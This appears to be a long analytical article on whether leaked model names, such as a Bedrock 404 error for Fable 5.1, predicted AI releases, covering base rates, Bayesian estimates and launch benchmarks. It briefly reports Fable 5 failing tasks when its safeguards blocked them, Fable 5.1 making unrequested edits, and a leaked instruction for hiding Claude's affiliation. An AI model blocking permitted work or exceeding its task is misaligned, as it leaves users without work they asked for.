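| 24 August | Melon and Marshmallow are below Fable's level | Developers and early testers | No public model has either name | Never settled |
| 24 August | Marshmallow is Opus 5.1 | Guess | The next Opus was 5.5 | Wrong |
| 27 August | Release could come on 28 August | @synthwavedd | Release came on 1 September | Wrong by four days |
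| 27 August | Perhaps a Sonnet 5.1 too | @synthwavedd | The next Sonnet was 5.5 | Wrong |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in Claude Code | Anthropic's software | Both launched that day | Right |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 in support documents | Support pages | Launched hours later | Right |

Four of the claims in the table and the Bedrock 404 all come from @synthwavedd, so they should not count as five separate reasons to expect a launch. The claims about the test, Astra and the date could all rest on a single contact at Anthropic, and if that contact was mistaken or invented, none of the three would be reliable. Websites that repeated the posts added no new evidence.

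Before the 404, @synthwavedd was right that a new Fable model was close, but none of the details that can be checked was correct. The 404 differed from those earlier claims because other people could have repeated the test without trusting the account. It was still not wholly independent of the earlier posts, since someone who already expects Fable 5.1 is much more likely to try that name on Bedrock and to see meaning in an odd reply.

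It is unclear whether the melon and marshmallow names were independent of @synthwavedd. Neither Chinese report identifies the developer who first found them, and the reports are so similar in timing and content that they probably drew on the same posts. Anthropic put the entries in Claude Code, so those were independent of @synthwavedd.

### The prediction market

Polymarket, a site where users trade contracts on future events, also had contracts on when Anthropic would release its next "Mythos-class" model to the public. Each contract paid a dollar if the release came by a certain date and nothing otherwise, so a price of 45 cents would normally suggest a 45 percent chance of a release by then.

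These prices were much weaker evidence than that. Orrery's *Next Mythos-Class Model released by September 15, 2026?*, which tracks one of the contracts, shows a price of 40 cents on 8 August, after total trading of $21.33. Orrery's *Next Mythos-Class Model released by September 9, 2026?* shows a price of 45 cents on 21 August, two days after the limited-test claim, but nobody had ever traded that contract. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was 47 cents. If the 45 cents was the midpoint, buyers were offering about 21 cents and sellers were asking about 69.

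The 21 August price is also the last one available, so it is impossible to tell whether the market moved after the 27 August claim or the Bedrock error. The market held so little money that one person with a few hundred dollars could have moved the price a long way. A jump on 31 August might therefore have reflected only one trader's reaction to reading RuntimeWire.

Traders who bet on a launch would win only if Fable 5.1 itself was available to the public before the deadline. Under the rules, a private test did not count as a release, and neither did a version name on Anthropic's website if the public could not use the model. Mythos 5.1, which had limited access, would not have counted either.

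One of the deadlines was 31 August. Struct's *next mythos class model released by august 31 2026* shows 28 traders and about $1,000 of trading. The contract ran on US Eastern time and expired about fourteen hours before Anthropic's announcement. Anyone who bought it because of @synthwavedd's Friday date and held it until it expired would have lost their whole stake.

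## Model names found before launch in other cases

People had made similar guesses about Fable 5 in June, while the US government's order kept it off the market. AWS's documents listed the model as active by 25 June, and customers regained access on 1 July. The listing appears to have been an early sign of the model's return.

AWS's model card for Fable 5 listed the "model lifecycle" as "Active" on 25 June, but this probably wasn't a sign of anything. A copy of the card from 11 June, the day before the suspension, has the same entry, so the later listing is news only if AWS changed the card during the outage and then changed it back. It is unclear whether it did. The field is next to the model's launch and end-of-life dates, so it seems to record how close a model is to retirement, and Fable 5 had not been retired.

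A documentation writer is also unlikely to have known the date, because the return depended on the government, which lifted the controls only on 30 June. Classmethod notes that Anthropic had first consulted officials and trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique behind the order more than 99 percent of the time. Someone at Amazon may have known by 25 June that the talks were going well, but the model card is poor evidence of that.

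### "Fable 5 Max" and Fruitcake

During the outage on 12 June, people also saw the label "Fable 5 Max". It most likely referred to Fable 5 at "max", its highest effort level. AWS's card describes a single Fable 5 with an adjustable effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic also sells a subscription called Max, which could also explain why the two words appeared together. Anthropic never released a separate model called Fable 5 Max.

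There was a much better early sign of the original Fable 5 launch. On the weekend of 6 and 7 June, developers found the names Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fruitcake EAP in what the technology news site TheWinCentral vaguely calls "backend updates". The site also cited a claim on the programmers' forum Hacker News that Fable 5 would come out the next day. It did, two or three days after the names appeared. People had good reason to expect the launch, since Anthropic had said after releasing Opus 4.8 that it hoped to release a Mythos-class model to the public within weeks.

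Fruitcake never came out under that name. TheWinCentral guessed that it was an experimental version for long programming tasks. The food name and the "EAP" match the melon and marshmallow IDs that developers found in August, so Fruitcake was probably another code name for early testers. The model may have been Fable 5 itself.

### Sonnet 5 on Google's cloud

The closest parallel to the Bedrock error comes from Vertex AI, Google's counterpart to Bedrock. On the weekend of 31 January 2026, a screenshot of a Vertex error log circulated on X. It contained the ID `claude-sonnet-5@20260203`, for a model that Anthropic had not announced. Intelligibberish's *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Spotted in Vertex AI Logs* (2026), a blog post from 5 February, describes what happened next. A developer named Ben Taleb Jr. ran a script that requested several model IDs from Google's servers and compared the errors:

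- `claude-sonnet-99`, an invented ID, got a 404.
- `claude-sonnet-5` got a 403 ("forbidden").
- `claude-opus-4.6`, another unannounced model, also got a 403.

This test used the same method as the Bedrock test, but its result is easier to interpret because a 403 suggests that a model exists even without a comparison. The invented ID also returned a 404, so Google probably wasn't refusing every request. Intelligibberish concluded that Anthropic "clearly" had at least one unreleased model on Google's servers, and possibly two.

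Opus 4.6 came out the same day, according to Google's announcement, *Announcing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Vertex AI* (Gerstenhaber, 2026), but Sonnet 5 did not. The next Sonnet was Sonnet 4.6, on 17 February. *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (Willison, 2026) dates Sonnet 5's release to the morning of 30 June. By then the screenshot was about 150 days old.

The same test, run by the same person, was accurate to within days for one name but off by five months for the other. One possible reason is that Anthropic changed the name. WaveSpeed's *Claude Sonnet 5 API Watch* (2026), a post by a company that sells access to AI models, states that the ID belonged to an internal version that Anthropic renamed and released as Sonnet 4.6. This fits the dates, but WaveSpeed gives no source. Anthropic could also have planned a Sonnet 5 for February and postponed it.

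Intelligibberish writes the Opus ID in the test with a full stop, `claude-opus-4.6`, whereas Anthropic's IDs use hyphens, as in `claude-opus-4-5@20251101`. This may be the blogger's slip. But if Taleb's script sent the version with the full stop, Google returned a 403 for an ID that probably didn't exist, and the 403 for Sonnet 5 is much weaker evidence than it seems. Testing a few more invented names, such as `claude-sonnet-6`, would have helped to show whether Google also returns a 403 for models that don't exist.

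Readers have mistaken the date in a model ID for the launch date. Çıtak's *Anthropic “Fennec” leak signals imminent Claude Sonnet 5 launch* (2026), dated 4 February, used the last eight digits of the model's ID to suggest that it might launch on 3 February. The Opus 4.5 ID was a reason to doubt this, because its digits stand for 1 November 2025 and the model came out on 24 November. The digits seem to give the date of a particular version of the model, which the company may then test for weeks.

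CometAPI, another seller of model access, read the error codes the opposite way. It wrote that developers had received 404 errors for Sonnet 5 IDs, and that these showed Google had already set the model up. In Taleb's test, a request for a model that did not exist returned a 404. If both 403 and 404 errors count as signs of a launch, neither can be evidence against one.

Once people believed in the model, they added details. The forum post *Vertex AI error log showing model ID claude-sonnet-5@20260203* lists a price half that of Opus 4.5, a million-token context window and training on Google's chips. Intelligibberish was rightly sceptical of the price, but turned "50 percent cheaper" into $7.50 per million output tokens against $75, which is 90 percent cheaper. Sonnet 4.6 cost $15, and Anthropic (2026) launched Sonnet 5 at $10. The context window was correct for Sonnet 4.6, although a million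 tokens was not hard to guess by then.

### Names in web pages and code

The other cases involve text that someone at a company had written, so they don't depend on how a server words its errors.

In February 2025, Tibor Blaho, who often finds unreleased features in AI products, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Bedrock's website. TestingCatalog (2025), a site that covers such finds, expected Anthropic to announce the model at an Amazon event on 26 February. AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) is dated 24 February, two days earlier. The exact day of the find is unclear, so the time between the find and the launch can't be calculated. The leak was unusually informative because the page had a full description of the model, including a choice between quick answers and "extended thinking", which turned out to be its main new feature. A company writes a description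 like that when the product is nearly ready, but it may register an ID much earlier.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro appeared on Vertex AI on 5 November 2025 as `gemini-3-pro-preview-11-2025`. TestingCatalog (2025) took the date in the ID to mean that selected users would get a preview in November, with a wider release probably in December. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* gives the release date as 18 November and the ID as `gemini-3-pro-preview`, without the date. The launch was a public preview, so most people could try the model sooner than TestingCatalog expected. The date in the earlier ID matched the launch month, perhaps because Google had labelled the model by its release month rather than the day it finished a version.

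OpenAI's own programmers revealed GPT-5.4 before its launch. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that on 27 February an engineer opened a pull request (a proposed change to a program) in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, that mentioned the model. A second pull request included a command to "toggle Fast mode for GPT-5.4". eWeek's *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)* reported that OpenAI removed both mentions within hours, and that an employee posted and then deleted a screenshot with GPT-5.4 in the menu of models. Two mentions in a week, one of them tied to a new feature, were very unlikely to be typing errors. The model came out on 5 March, six days after the first pull request (Willison, 2026, *Introducing GPT‑5.4*).

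PiunikaWeb also relayed a claim that `alpha-gpt-5.4` had appeared in a public list of models, but warned that nobody else had confirmed it. The launch made the claim look more credible, but was not evidence that the sighting was real.

Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March 2026 that Anthropic was testing a model called Mythos, after finding unpublished material in a public data store. Anthropic confirmed the testing, the only such confirmation among these cases. A draft blog post in that material also used the name Capybara for a tier of models larger and more expensive than Opus, but Anthropic never sold a tier by that name. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited group in April and Fable 5 to the general public 75 days after the leak.

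Five days after the Mythos leak, Anthropic mistakenly uploaded the source code of Claude Code to npm, where it normally publishes only the finished program (Fortune, 2026). People who searched the code found the names of two unreleased models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.8. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, sixteen days after the upload. Sonnet 4.8 was never released, and The Decoder (2026) names Sonnet 4.6 as the predecessor of Sonnet 5.

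The context of the two names, `opus-4-7` and `sonnet-4-8`, should have made people more careful. A mirror of the code, *source dump of claude code*, shows that they come from instructions for hiding Claude's connection to Anthropic when it works on public projects. Claude must not mention "unreleased model version numbers", and the two names are given as examples. An engineer might have taken them from Anthropic's actual plans or made up two plausible numbers. Opus 4.7 was the obvious next Opus. Sonnet 4.8 would have skipped a number, which is an odd thing to invent, so Anthropic may have planned one and changed its mind.

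WaveSpeed's *Claude Sonnet 4.8* notes that the original post about the name put a question mark after it. Traders were also doubtful by May. A prediction market on whether Sonnet 4.8 would appear closed at 3 percent. WaveSpeed places that market on Polymarket, but the status page *Claude Sonnet 4.8* (2026) places it on Manifold, a rival site.

### Three questions

When people call a leak "confirmed", they may mean that the company released some model, released one with the leaked name, or released one soon. A leak can be right about one of these and wrong about another. The table counts a release as "soon" if it came within five weeks. That limit is arbitrary, but eight or ten weeks would give the same answers.

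| Name | Where and when | What readers expected | Did a model follow? | Under that name? | Soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Bedrock website, February 2025 | Launch on 26 February | Yes | Yes | Probably; launched 24 February, day of find unclear |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Vertex AI, 5 November 2025 | Preview in November | Yes | Yes | Yes, 13 days |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Vertex AI error log, 31 January or 1 February 2026 | Launch on 3 February or that week | Yes, Sonnet 4.6 after 16 or 17 days | Yes, but only on 30 June | No, 149 or 150 days |
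| Claude Opus 4.6 | Vertex AI error codes, by 5 February 2026 | A launch at some point | Yes | Yes | Yes, 5 days at most |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex code, 27 February 2026 | Launch soon | Yes | Yes | Yes, 6 days |
| Claude Mythos | Draft blog post, 26 March 2026 | A model above Opus | Yes, for a limited group | Yes, Mythos Preview | Yes, in April |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code source, 31 March 2026 | The next Opus | Yes | Yes | Yes, 16 days |
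| Claude Sonnet 4.8 | Claude Code source, 31 March 2026 | The next Sonnet | Yes, Sonnet 5 | No | No, 91 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | "Backend updates", 6 or 7 June 2026 | Launch on 9 June | Yes | Yes | Yes, 2 or 3 days |
| Claude Fruitcake EAP | "Backend updates", 6 or 7 June 2026 | An experimental version | Unclear | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5 Max | Label during the outage, 12 June 2026 | Perhaps a separate model | No | No | No |
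| Claude Fable 5 (return) | AWS documents, by 25 June 2026 | The model's return | The same model returned | Yes | Yes, 6 days |

Excluding the return of Fable 5, which was not a new model, there are eleven leaked names. Models followed for nine of them. Eight of those models eventually appeared under the leaked name, seven of them within five weeks.

The first of these figures is almost worthless as evidence. On at least three-quarters of the days between 5 February and 24 July 2026, Anthropic's next public model launch was no more than five weeks away. Someone who invented a leak on a random day and predicted "a new Claude soon" would usually have been right. A correct name is better evidence, but many names are easy to guess. Opus 4.7, for example, was likely to follow Opus 4.6.

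The accuracy of the Sonnet 5 leak also depends on what people wanted to learn from it. If the ID belonged to the model that became Sonnet 4.6, the leak was right about the model and the timing but wrong about the name. It would still have helped a developer who only wanted to know whether to put off a big project for a few weeks. If the ID belonged to a real Sonnet 5 that Anthropic held back, the leak would have misled that developer, because the name was right but the timing was badly wrong.

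Only two of the eleven names were found by comparing error codes, both in Taleb's test. One model came out within days and the other after five months, but two cases are too few to give a success rate for this method. The names found in web pages and code did better, but they are of little help in judging how reliably a 404 from Bedrock points to an upcoming model.

### Why the success rate is too high

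Seven out of eleven is 64 percent, but the true rate is almost certainly lower, because the table includes only cases that people wrote about, and people write more about leaks that come true. A site that predicts a launch correctly has a reason to return to the story, as TestingCatalog did when it put the news of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the top of its earlier article. When a predicted launch doesn't happen, there is no particular day on which to report it, so most wrong leaks get no follow-up.

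People also search for signs after a launch, and will often find an early mention of the model's name in a month of posts. Nobody does the same search for a model that never appeared, unless the rumour was already famous. The list includes Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.8 largely because so many people believed in them, and it would not include an obscure ID that one developer posted in April and everyone ignored.

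The size of the distortion depends on how much more likely people are to record a correct leak than a wrong one. Suppose that half of all leaked names prove correct within five weeks, and that people record 90 percent of the correct ones but only 30 percent of the wrong ones. Out of a hundred leaks, the record would contain 45 correct ones and 15 wrong ones, so the success rate would appear to be 75 percent instead of 50.

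The odds in the record are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two recording rates, which is three in this example. The table has odds of seven to four, so if correct leaks were three times as likely to get into it, the true odds would be seven to twelve, a probability of about 37 percent. The factor of three is made up, and nobody knows the real one, but any factor above 1.75 would mean that the method fails more often than it works.

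A leaker's reputation can mislead in the same way. Readers usually judge a leaker on the hits they remember, and an account that posts often enough will have some hits even if most of its posts are wrong. In 2025, BGR told readers there was no reason to distrust the Claude 3.7 Sonnet leak, partly because Blaho had been accurate about other releases. That is a sensible reason to take a leaker seriously, and Blaho was right again.

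Some misses stay visible. WaveSpeed complained that articles announcing Sonnet 5 in February were still at the top of Google's results long after they had proved wrong. Anthropic was always likely to release a model called Sonnet 5 eventually, so a reader who found those articles in July could easily have thought they had been correct.

A record of leaks also leaves out launches with no known leak. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and no sourced sighting of the name from before that day is known. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes work that the models did in prerelease testing, so they were running before the launch. The absence of a leak is therefore weak evidence that no launch is coming, though such cases don't affect how often a leaked name is followed by a launch.

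### What a fair count would need

A fair count would have to start before anyone knows the outcomes. Someone would choose a fixed set of places to watch, such as the model lists on Bedrock and Vertex AI and the public code of Codex and Claude Code, and record every unfamiliar name on the day it appears, even if it looks silly or unimportant. For tests like Taleb's, they would have to run the same script every week with the same account and include many well-formed invented names to detect false alarms.

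The scoring rules would also have to come first. They would include a deadline and cover renamed models and models that only a few customers can use. These choices affect the result. The table counts Mythos as a success because a limited group got it in April, but a rule requiring a public launch under the leaked name would make it a miss. Counting Capybara as a separate name would add another miss. With both changes, the result would be six out of twelve.

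Names found together may also not be independent evidence. The eleven names come from only eight sightings, because Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 appeared in one episode on Vertex AI, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.8 were in one file, and Fable 5 and Fruitcake turned up on the same weekend. If someone at Anthropic had invented the examples in Claude Code's instructions, neither Opus 4.7 nor Sonnet 4.8 would have been evidence of an upcoming model.

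The count would then need a baseline, such as the record of someone who ignores leaks and always predicts that the next number in each series will arrive within five weeks. If leaks predict releases no better than that, they add nothing to what anyone could guess from Anthropic's past releases.

Even if the eleven names in the table were independent and randomly chosen, they would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 85 percent. Estimating the rate to within ten points either way would take roughly a hundred names, which probably means watching several companies for a few years.

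## How strong the evidence was on 31 August

Past cases are too few to give a success rate for tests that compare error codes, so a reader on 31 August had to judge the Bedrock error on its own details. Its strength depended on which of these claims the reader wanted to draw from it:

- Bedrock had a record of an ID for Fable 5.1.
- Anthropic was preparing a release under that name.
- The release was near.

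The 404 is direct evidence only that Bedrock had a record, because Amazon's software produced the error and could reflect only what Amazon had set up. Readers who concluded that Anthropic was preparing a release also had to assume that Amazon registers only names Anthropic means to use. They couldn't tell whether the release was near without knowing how long before a launch Amazon registers a name, and the only hint was that the creation time on Fable 5's record was eight days before that model's launch. RuntimeWire's phrase "may be underway" referred to preparations, so it already went beyond what the error directly supported.

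### Other explanations

The alternative explanation that most weakens the evidence is that Bedrock returns one error for any ID in a familiar format and another for gibberish. Its software may first check whether an ID starts with a known company and product line, such as `anthropic.claude-`, and only then look for the particular model. `anthropic.banana` would then fail the first check and `anthropic.claude-fable-5-1` the second, with different errors, even if Amazon had no record of either. This is quite plausible, since AWS documents both a 400 and a 404 for incorrect IDs and doesn't explain the difference. If this caused the error, it was not evidence of anything at Anthropic.

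Amazon might also have reserved the name. An engineer could have entered several likely Claude IDs in advance, to save time later or to test the software. Bedrock would then have had a record of Fable 5.1 even if nobody had decided to release it. This seems unlikely, because the `anthropic.` prefix already keeps other developers from taking Anthropic's names, so Amazon didn't need to register them early to protect them, as people often do with web addresses.

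A private trial is much easier to believe. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), customers can get Mythos 5.1 only through its trusted access programmes. A cloud service that carries a model on such terms has a record of a model that most customers can't use, possibly for months. AInauten's *Anthropic Fable 5.1 Enters Beta for August 2026 Release* (2026), an aggregator's summary dated 28 July, claimed that outsiders were already testing Fable 5.1 in a "red team portal", where testers try to make a model misbehave before its release. The page lists a single source, and nobody is known to have confirmed the portal. But if some testers were using the model through Bedrock, the 404 could have been weeks old when @synthwavedd noticed it. Anthropic would still have been preparing a release, but the error would have shown very little about the release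 date.

A cancelled or postponed plan could have left the same trace. In early February, a similar test on Google's cloud suggested that Sonnet 5 existed, and the model came out five months later. Amazon has no obvious reason to delete a closed record quickly, since it costs almost nothing to keep and customers aren't supposed to see it.

Regional differences are a weaker objection. In July, the same Fable 5 ID had produced different errors from Northern Virginia and Tokyo. If @synthwavedd sent the invalid names to one Region and Fable 5.1 to another, the Regions alone might explain the different errors, but that would have been a careless test. If both requests went to the same Region and Fable 5.1 was merely missing there, Amazon presumably had it in another Region, which is most of what the test was meant to find out.

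### What a client program can do to an error

The error might also have changed before it reached the tester's screen. Many people use Bedrock through another company's program, which reads Amazon's reply and displays its own message. When Fable 5 was new, this misled users and some staff of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

A customer who had connected Cursor to an AWS account reported a problem in *Bedrock – Fable 5*, a thread on Cursor's support forum. Opus 4.8 worked, but `global.anthropic.claude-fable-5` produced only "Unable to reach the model provider". A reply from Cursor said that Bedrock didn't recognise the ID because Fable 5 wasn't available there yet. Another customer then used the same ID in a request sent directly to Bedrock and got normal answers.

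The longer error that a customer posted in *Claude Fable 5 not available with Amazon Bedrock* showed the real cause. Bedrock had found ten faults in the request, which concerned tools that Cursor had listed without names. Cursor had added its own headline and labelled the error `ERROR_OPENAI`, although OpenAI was not involved. In another thread, *Fable-5 via AWS Bedrock not working*, Cursor's staff accepted that the problem was on their side and not in the customer's AWS settings.

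After Cursor's repair, a customer in *Bedrock – Fable 5* got a different error, Amazon's message about data retention, even though they had changed the retention setting and could use the model in direct requests. Cursor's staff pointed out that the setting applies to one Region at a time and can be made for a single project or the whole account. They suggested checking the Region, the scope of the setting and the credentials, and this solved the problem.

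In these threads, a client program made a working model look absent. A client program could also have made Fable 5.1 look hidden when it wasn't on Bedrock at all. For example, the client might reject `banana` itself because the name doesn't show which company the model belongs to, but pass `anthropic.claude-fable-5-1` on to Amazon. The tester would then see two different errors, only one of them from Bedrock. It is unclear whether @synthwavedd used a client program or sent the requests directly.

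### Checks that would have told them apart

Most of these explanations predict something that a tester could have looked for.

| Explanation | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Rule based on the shape of the ID | `claude-fable-5-3` and `claude-fable-4` get the same 404 as 5.1 |
| Reserved names | 5.2 and 5.3 get the 404, but `claude-fable-4` gets the error for invalid names |
| Private trial | A few accounts get an answer, and all others get the 404 |
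| Cancelled plan | The 404 lasts for months, or turns into the error for invalid names without a launch |
| Regional difference | The mismatch disappears when all requests go to one Region |
| Client software | The mismatch disappears in direct requests to Bedrock |

`claude-fable-4` is the most useful name here. Anthropic started the Fable line at 5, so nobody had a reason to register a Fable 4, whereas Fable 5.2 was a real possibility and came out in November. Sonnet 5.1, which @synthwavedd had also mentioned and Anthropic never released, would have been another good choice. If its ID had also returned the 404, readers would have had good reason to suspect that the format of the name caused the error.

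Testing from several accounts would have ruled out accidents such as a wrong data-retention setting. But it would have done little to reveal a private trial, because customers in such trials have usually promised not to discuss them.

Repeating the test over time would have helped most with estimating when the model would launch. A 404 on one day doesn't show how long Bedrock has been returning it. If somebody had requested Fable 5.1 every morning in August and the reply had changed on the 30th, that would have been good evidence that Amazon was working on the model that weekend. If the reply had been the same since July, a launch in the next few days would have been much less certain.

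The basic comparison with invalid names is the only one of these checks that @synthwavedd or anyone else is known to have made. Others may have run more checks on 31 August without publishing the results.

### The error in numbers

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It combines the probability of a release before the evidence (the prior) with the probability of seeing the evidence if the release is coming and the probability of seeing it if it is not. Nobody knows these figures for the Bedrock error, so the ones below are invented to show which assumptions matter.

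Suppose a reader thought on the morning of 31 August that Fable 5.1 had a 50 percent chance of coming out within a week. Suppose also that Bedrock would return a distinct error 80 percent of the time if the release was that close, and 10 percent of the time if it wasn't. In 100 such situations, 50 would lead to a release within a week, and 40 of those would show the error. The other 50 would show it 5 times. The error would therefore appear 45 times, with a release following in 40 of them:

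0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 89 percent

The 10 percent figure is the most doubtful. It has to cover all the rival explanations, as well as the possibility that Anthropic was preparing Fable 5.1 for release in late September. If the true figure was 40 percent, the error would appear 20 times without a release, and the result would fall to 40 out of 60, or 67 percent.

A little doubt is enough to raise the 10 percent to 40. A reader might have given the shape-of-the-name explanation a one-in-three chance of being correct. Without a release, the error would always appear if that explanation were correct and would appear 10 percent of the time if it were not, which gives a weighted average of 40 percent. (The same doubt raises the 80 percent to about 87, but this changes the final result by less than two points.) Since nobody is known to have tried a well-formed invented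 name, 40 percent seems more accurate than 10.

The prior matters just as much, and it can be compared with a price from Kalshi, an American prediction market. *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) reports that before Anthropic's announcement, a contract on a new Mythos-class model reaching the public before 1 November was priced at 89 cents. (The match with the 89 percent above is a coincidence.) The contract counted models with the Fable name, so Fable 5.1 qualified. If the chance of a release was the same in each of the roughly nine weeks left, that price implies about a 22 percent chance for the first week.

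That is probably too low, because the August leaks pointed to an early date rather than an even spread. The price may also have already risen in response to the Bedrock report, in which case a prior based on it would already include some of that evidence. The price is still a better guide than Polymarket's barely traded contracts.

| Prior chance of release within a week | Chance of the error if so | Chance of the error if not | Result |
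|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 97% |
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 89% |
| 22% | 80% | 10% | 69% |
| 22% | 80% | 40% | 36% |

The rows with a prior of 80 percent describe a reader who had followed the leaks all month and believed most of them. AInauten had published the name Fable 5.1 five weeks earlier, and @synthwavedd had described a limited test and suggested a date. For this reader, the error raised the probability to 97 percent at best, a gain of 17 points, compared with 39 points for a reader who started at 50 percent. The evidence was equally strong for both, but a probability that starts at 80 percent can rise by at most 20 points.

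Even that gain is too large if the reader's 80 percent was based on @synthwavedd's earlier posts, because the calculation assumes that @synthwavedd ran the test properly and described it correctly.

Testers also had little reason to post the ordinary error for an invalid name. If they tried dozens of names on several clouds in August, somebody was fairly likely to get an odd reply by chance. This is another reason to prefer the rows with 40 percent.

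### Whether it was worth reporting

RuntimeWire had a good argument for publishing quickly, since nobody could reproduce the error after the launch. By publishing, it also let other people with AWS accounts know what to test while they still could. The article was hedged, and a wrong guess would have done little harm, because a developer who put off a decision about Fable 5 would have lost a few days at most.

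The argument against publishing is that the outlet had only one post on X, from an account whose suggested launch date had passed without a launch three days before. Nobody is known to have repeated the test. The clue was short-lived, but that doesn't excuse the omission, because a request for `anthropic.claude-fable-4` takes less time than writing an article. Hedges also tend to get lost when others repeat a story. AInauten's headline said, without a hedge, that Fable 5.1 had entered beta, based on one source. On Cursor's forum, after a mistaken explanation that Fable 5 wasn't on Bedrock, a customer concluded that "we'll need to wait for aws bedrock support", which already existed.

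Some people also bet money on such news before reading it properly. Kalshi had a separate contract on whether a model called Mythos would be released publicly by the end of the year. Hari describes it trading as high as 39 cents and as low as 13 within an hour of the September announcement, as buyers reacted to the name Mythos 5.1 and sellers then noticed that the public couldn't use it. That announcement was official and included the access rules, so those traders had much more to check than readers of a second-hand report about an error code.

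On balance, a short, hedged report was defensible, but it would have been much more useful to readers if RuntimeWire had included Bedrock's reply to at least one well-formed invented model name.

The launch does not prove that RuntimeWire was right to publish, because both sides of this argument could have expected it. If one reader put the chance of a launch within the week at 89 percent and another, who thought the evidence thin, put it at 67 percent, a launch was only about a third more likely on the first reader's figure than on the second's. It therefore barely helps to decide which of them had judged the error better. Deciding that would take many such reports, including the ones that came to nothing.

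Amazon put Fable 5.1 on sale the day after the error, so it almost certainly had a record of the model on 31 August. But Bedrock might have returned the same 404 without a record, because of the shape of the name, and the launch would still have gone ahead. A saved reply to a request for `anthropic.claude-fable-4` from that afternoon would be better evidence of what caused the error than the launch is.

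## What Anthropic released on 1 September

The Fable 5.1 that went on sale on 1 September was a new model. It scored higher than Fable 5 on most tests, blocked fewer harmless requests and cost less to run on long tasks. Mythos 5.1, the restricted version, shares its weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its answers) with Fable 5.1.

Only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 at first, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company was working with the US government to admit more. Its programme for life scientists had enrolled its first participants, but its programme for people who defend computer systems did not yet offer the model. Other businesses could use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests repairs.

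### Coding and office work

The table compares Fable 5.1 with its predecessor and with Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July. The scores come from the system card, which includes Anthropic's own test results and those from other organisations. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Task | Who ran it | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 technical jobs done with typed commands | Anthropic | 42.0% | 55.8% | 52.3% |
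| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 jobs from scientific research | Anthropic | 24.7% | 52.6% | 29.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict score | 108 long tasks with a mouse and keyboard | Anthropic | 36.1% | 41.7% | 39.6% |
| CursorBench 3.2.0 | Coding tasks typical of Cursor's users | Cursor | 70.5% | 73.4% | 70.0% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 very long engineering and research projects | Proximal | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
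| GDPval-AA v2 | 220 pieces of work from 44 occupations | Artificial Analysis | 1723 | 1853 | 1824 |
| AutomationBench | Business processes in simulated companies | Zapier's leaderboard | 17.1% | 31.4% | 26.9% |

The largest gain was 28 points, on Terminal-Bench-Science. Scientists wrote its tasks, and hidden tests check the files the model produces. The standard error is about 4 points, so chance can't explain the gain. A given model solves about two-thirds of these tasks either nearly always or almost never, which suggests that Fable 5.1 can now do some tasks that Fable 5 could hardly ever do.

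Anthropic ran both Terminal-Bench tests itself, but its older models have similar scores on the public leaderboards. The largest relevant difference is for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the leaderboard score is 44.5 percent. Using that score would reduce the gain from 14 points to 11.

The outside results are mostly less dramatic. Cursor found a gain of only 3 points, but at a little over half of Fable 5's cost per task. Proximal's projects include translating a physics program into another programming language, and the strongest models often work on a single project for close to 20 hours. Fable 5.1 had the best average on these projects and failed outright in 5 percent of attempts, compared with 8 percent for Fable 5.

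GDPval-AA uses ratings like those in chess. Judges compare two models' documents, slides or spreadsheets without knowing which model made which, and the winner gains points. On the usual chess scale, a 130-point lead means Fable 5.1 would win about 68 percent of comparisons with Fable 5. Its 29-point lead over Opus 5 means it would win about 54 percent, a difference few office workers would notice.

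Some of the near-doubling in the AutomationBench score may come from looser safeguards rather than greater ability. Fable 5 scored zero on a task whenever its safeguards were triggered, and Anthropic mentions no such zeros for Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on a few tests. FrontierCode tests whether a model can write changes that a software project could accept without editing, and any change to a file outside the task counts as a failure. On the main set of FrontierCode tasks, Fable 5.1's best score was 50.9 percent, down from 53.5 for Fable 5. The longer Fable 5.1 worked, the more often it added small edits that nobody had requested. It also scored a point lower on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, though both models had nearly perfect scores.

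METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, assessed Mythos 5.1 before the launch. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. METR concluded that the model was probably more capable than any then available to the public, and especially strong on tasks where it could measure its progress by a clear score. The model was still below expert level at open-ended research and judging arguments, and METR doubted that it could reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

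Anthropic also asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to 12 target molecules, and two outside organisations tested the designs. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 percent. Buyers of Fable 5.1 may not get the same help, because its safeguards pass life-science research to an Opus model.

### The gap between Fable and Mythos

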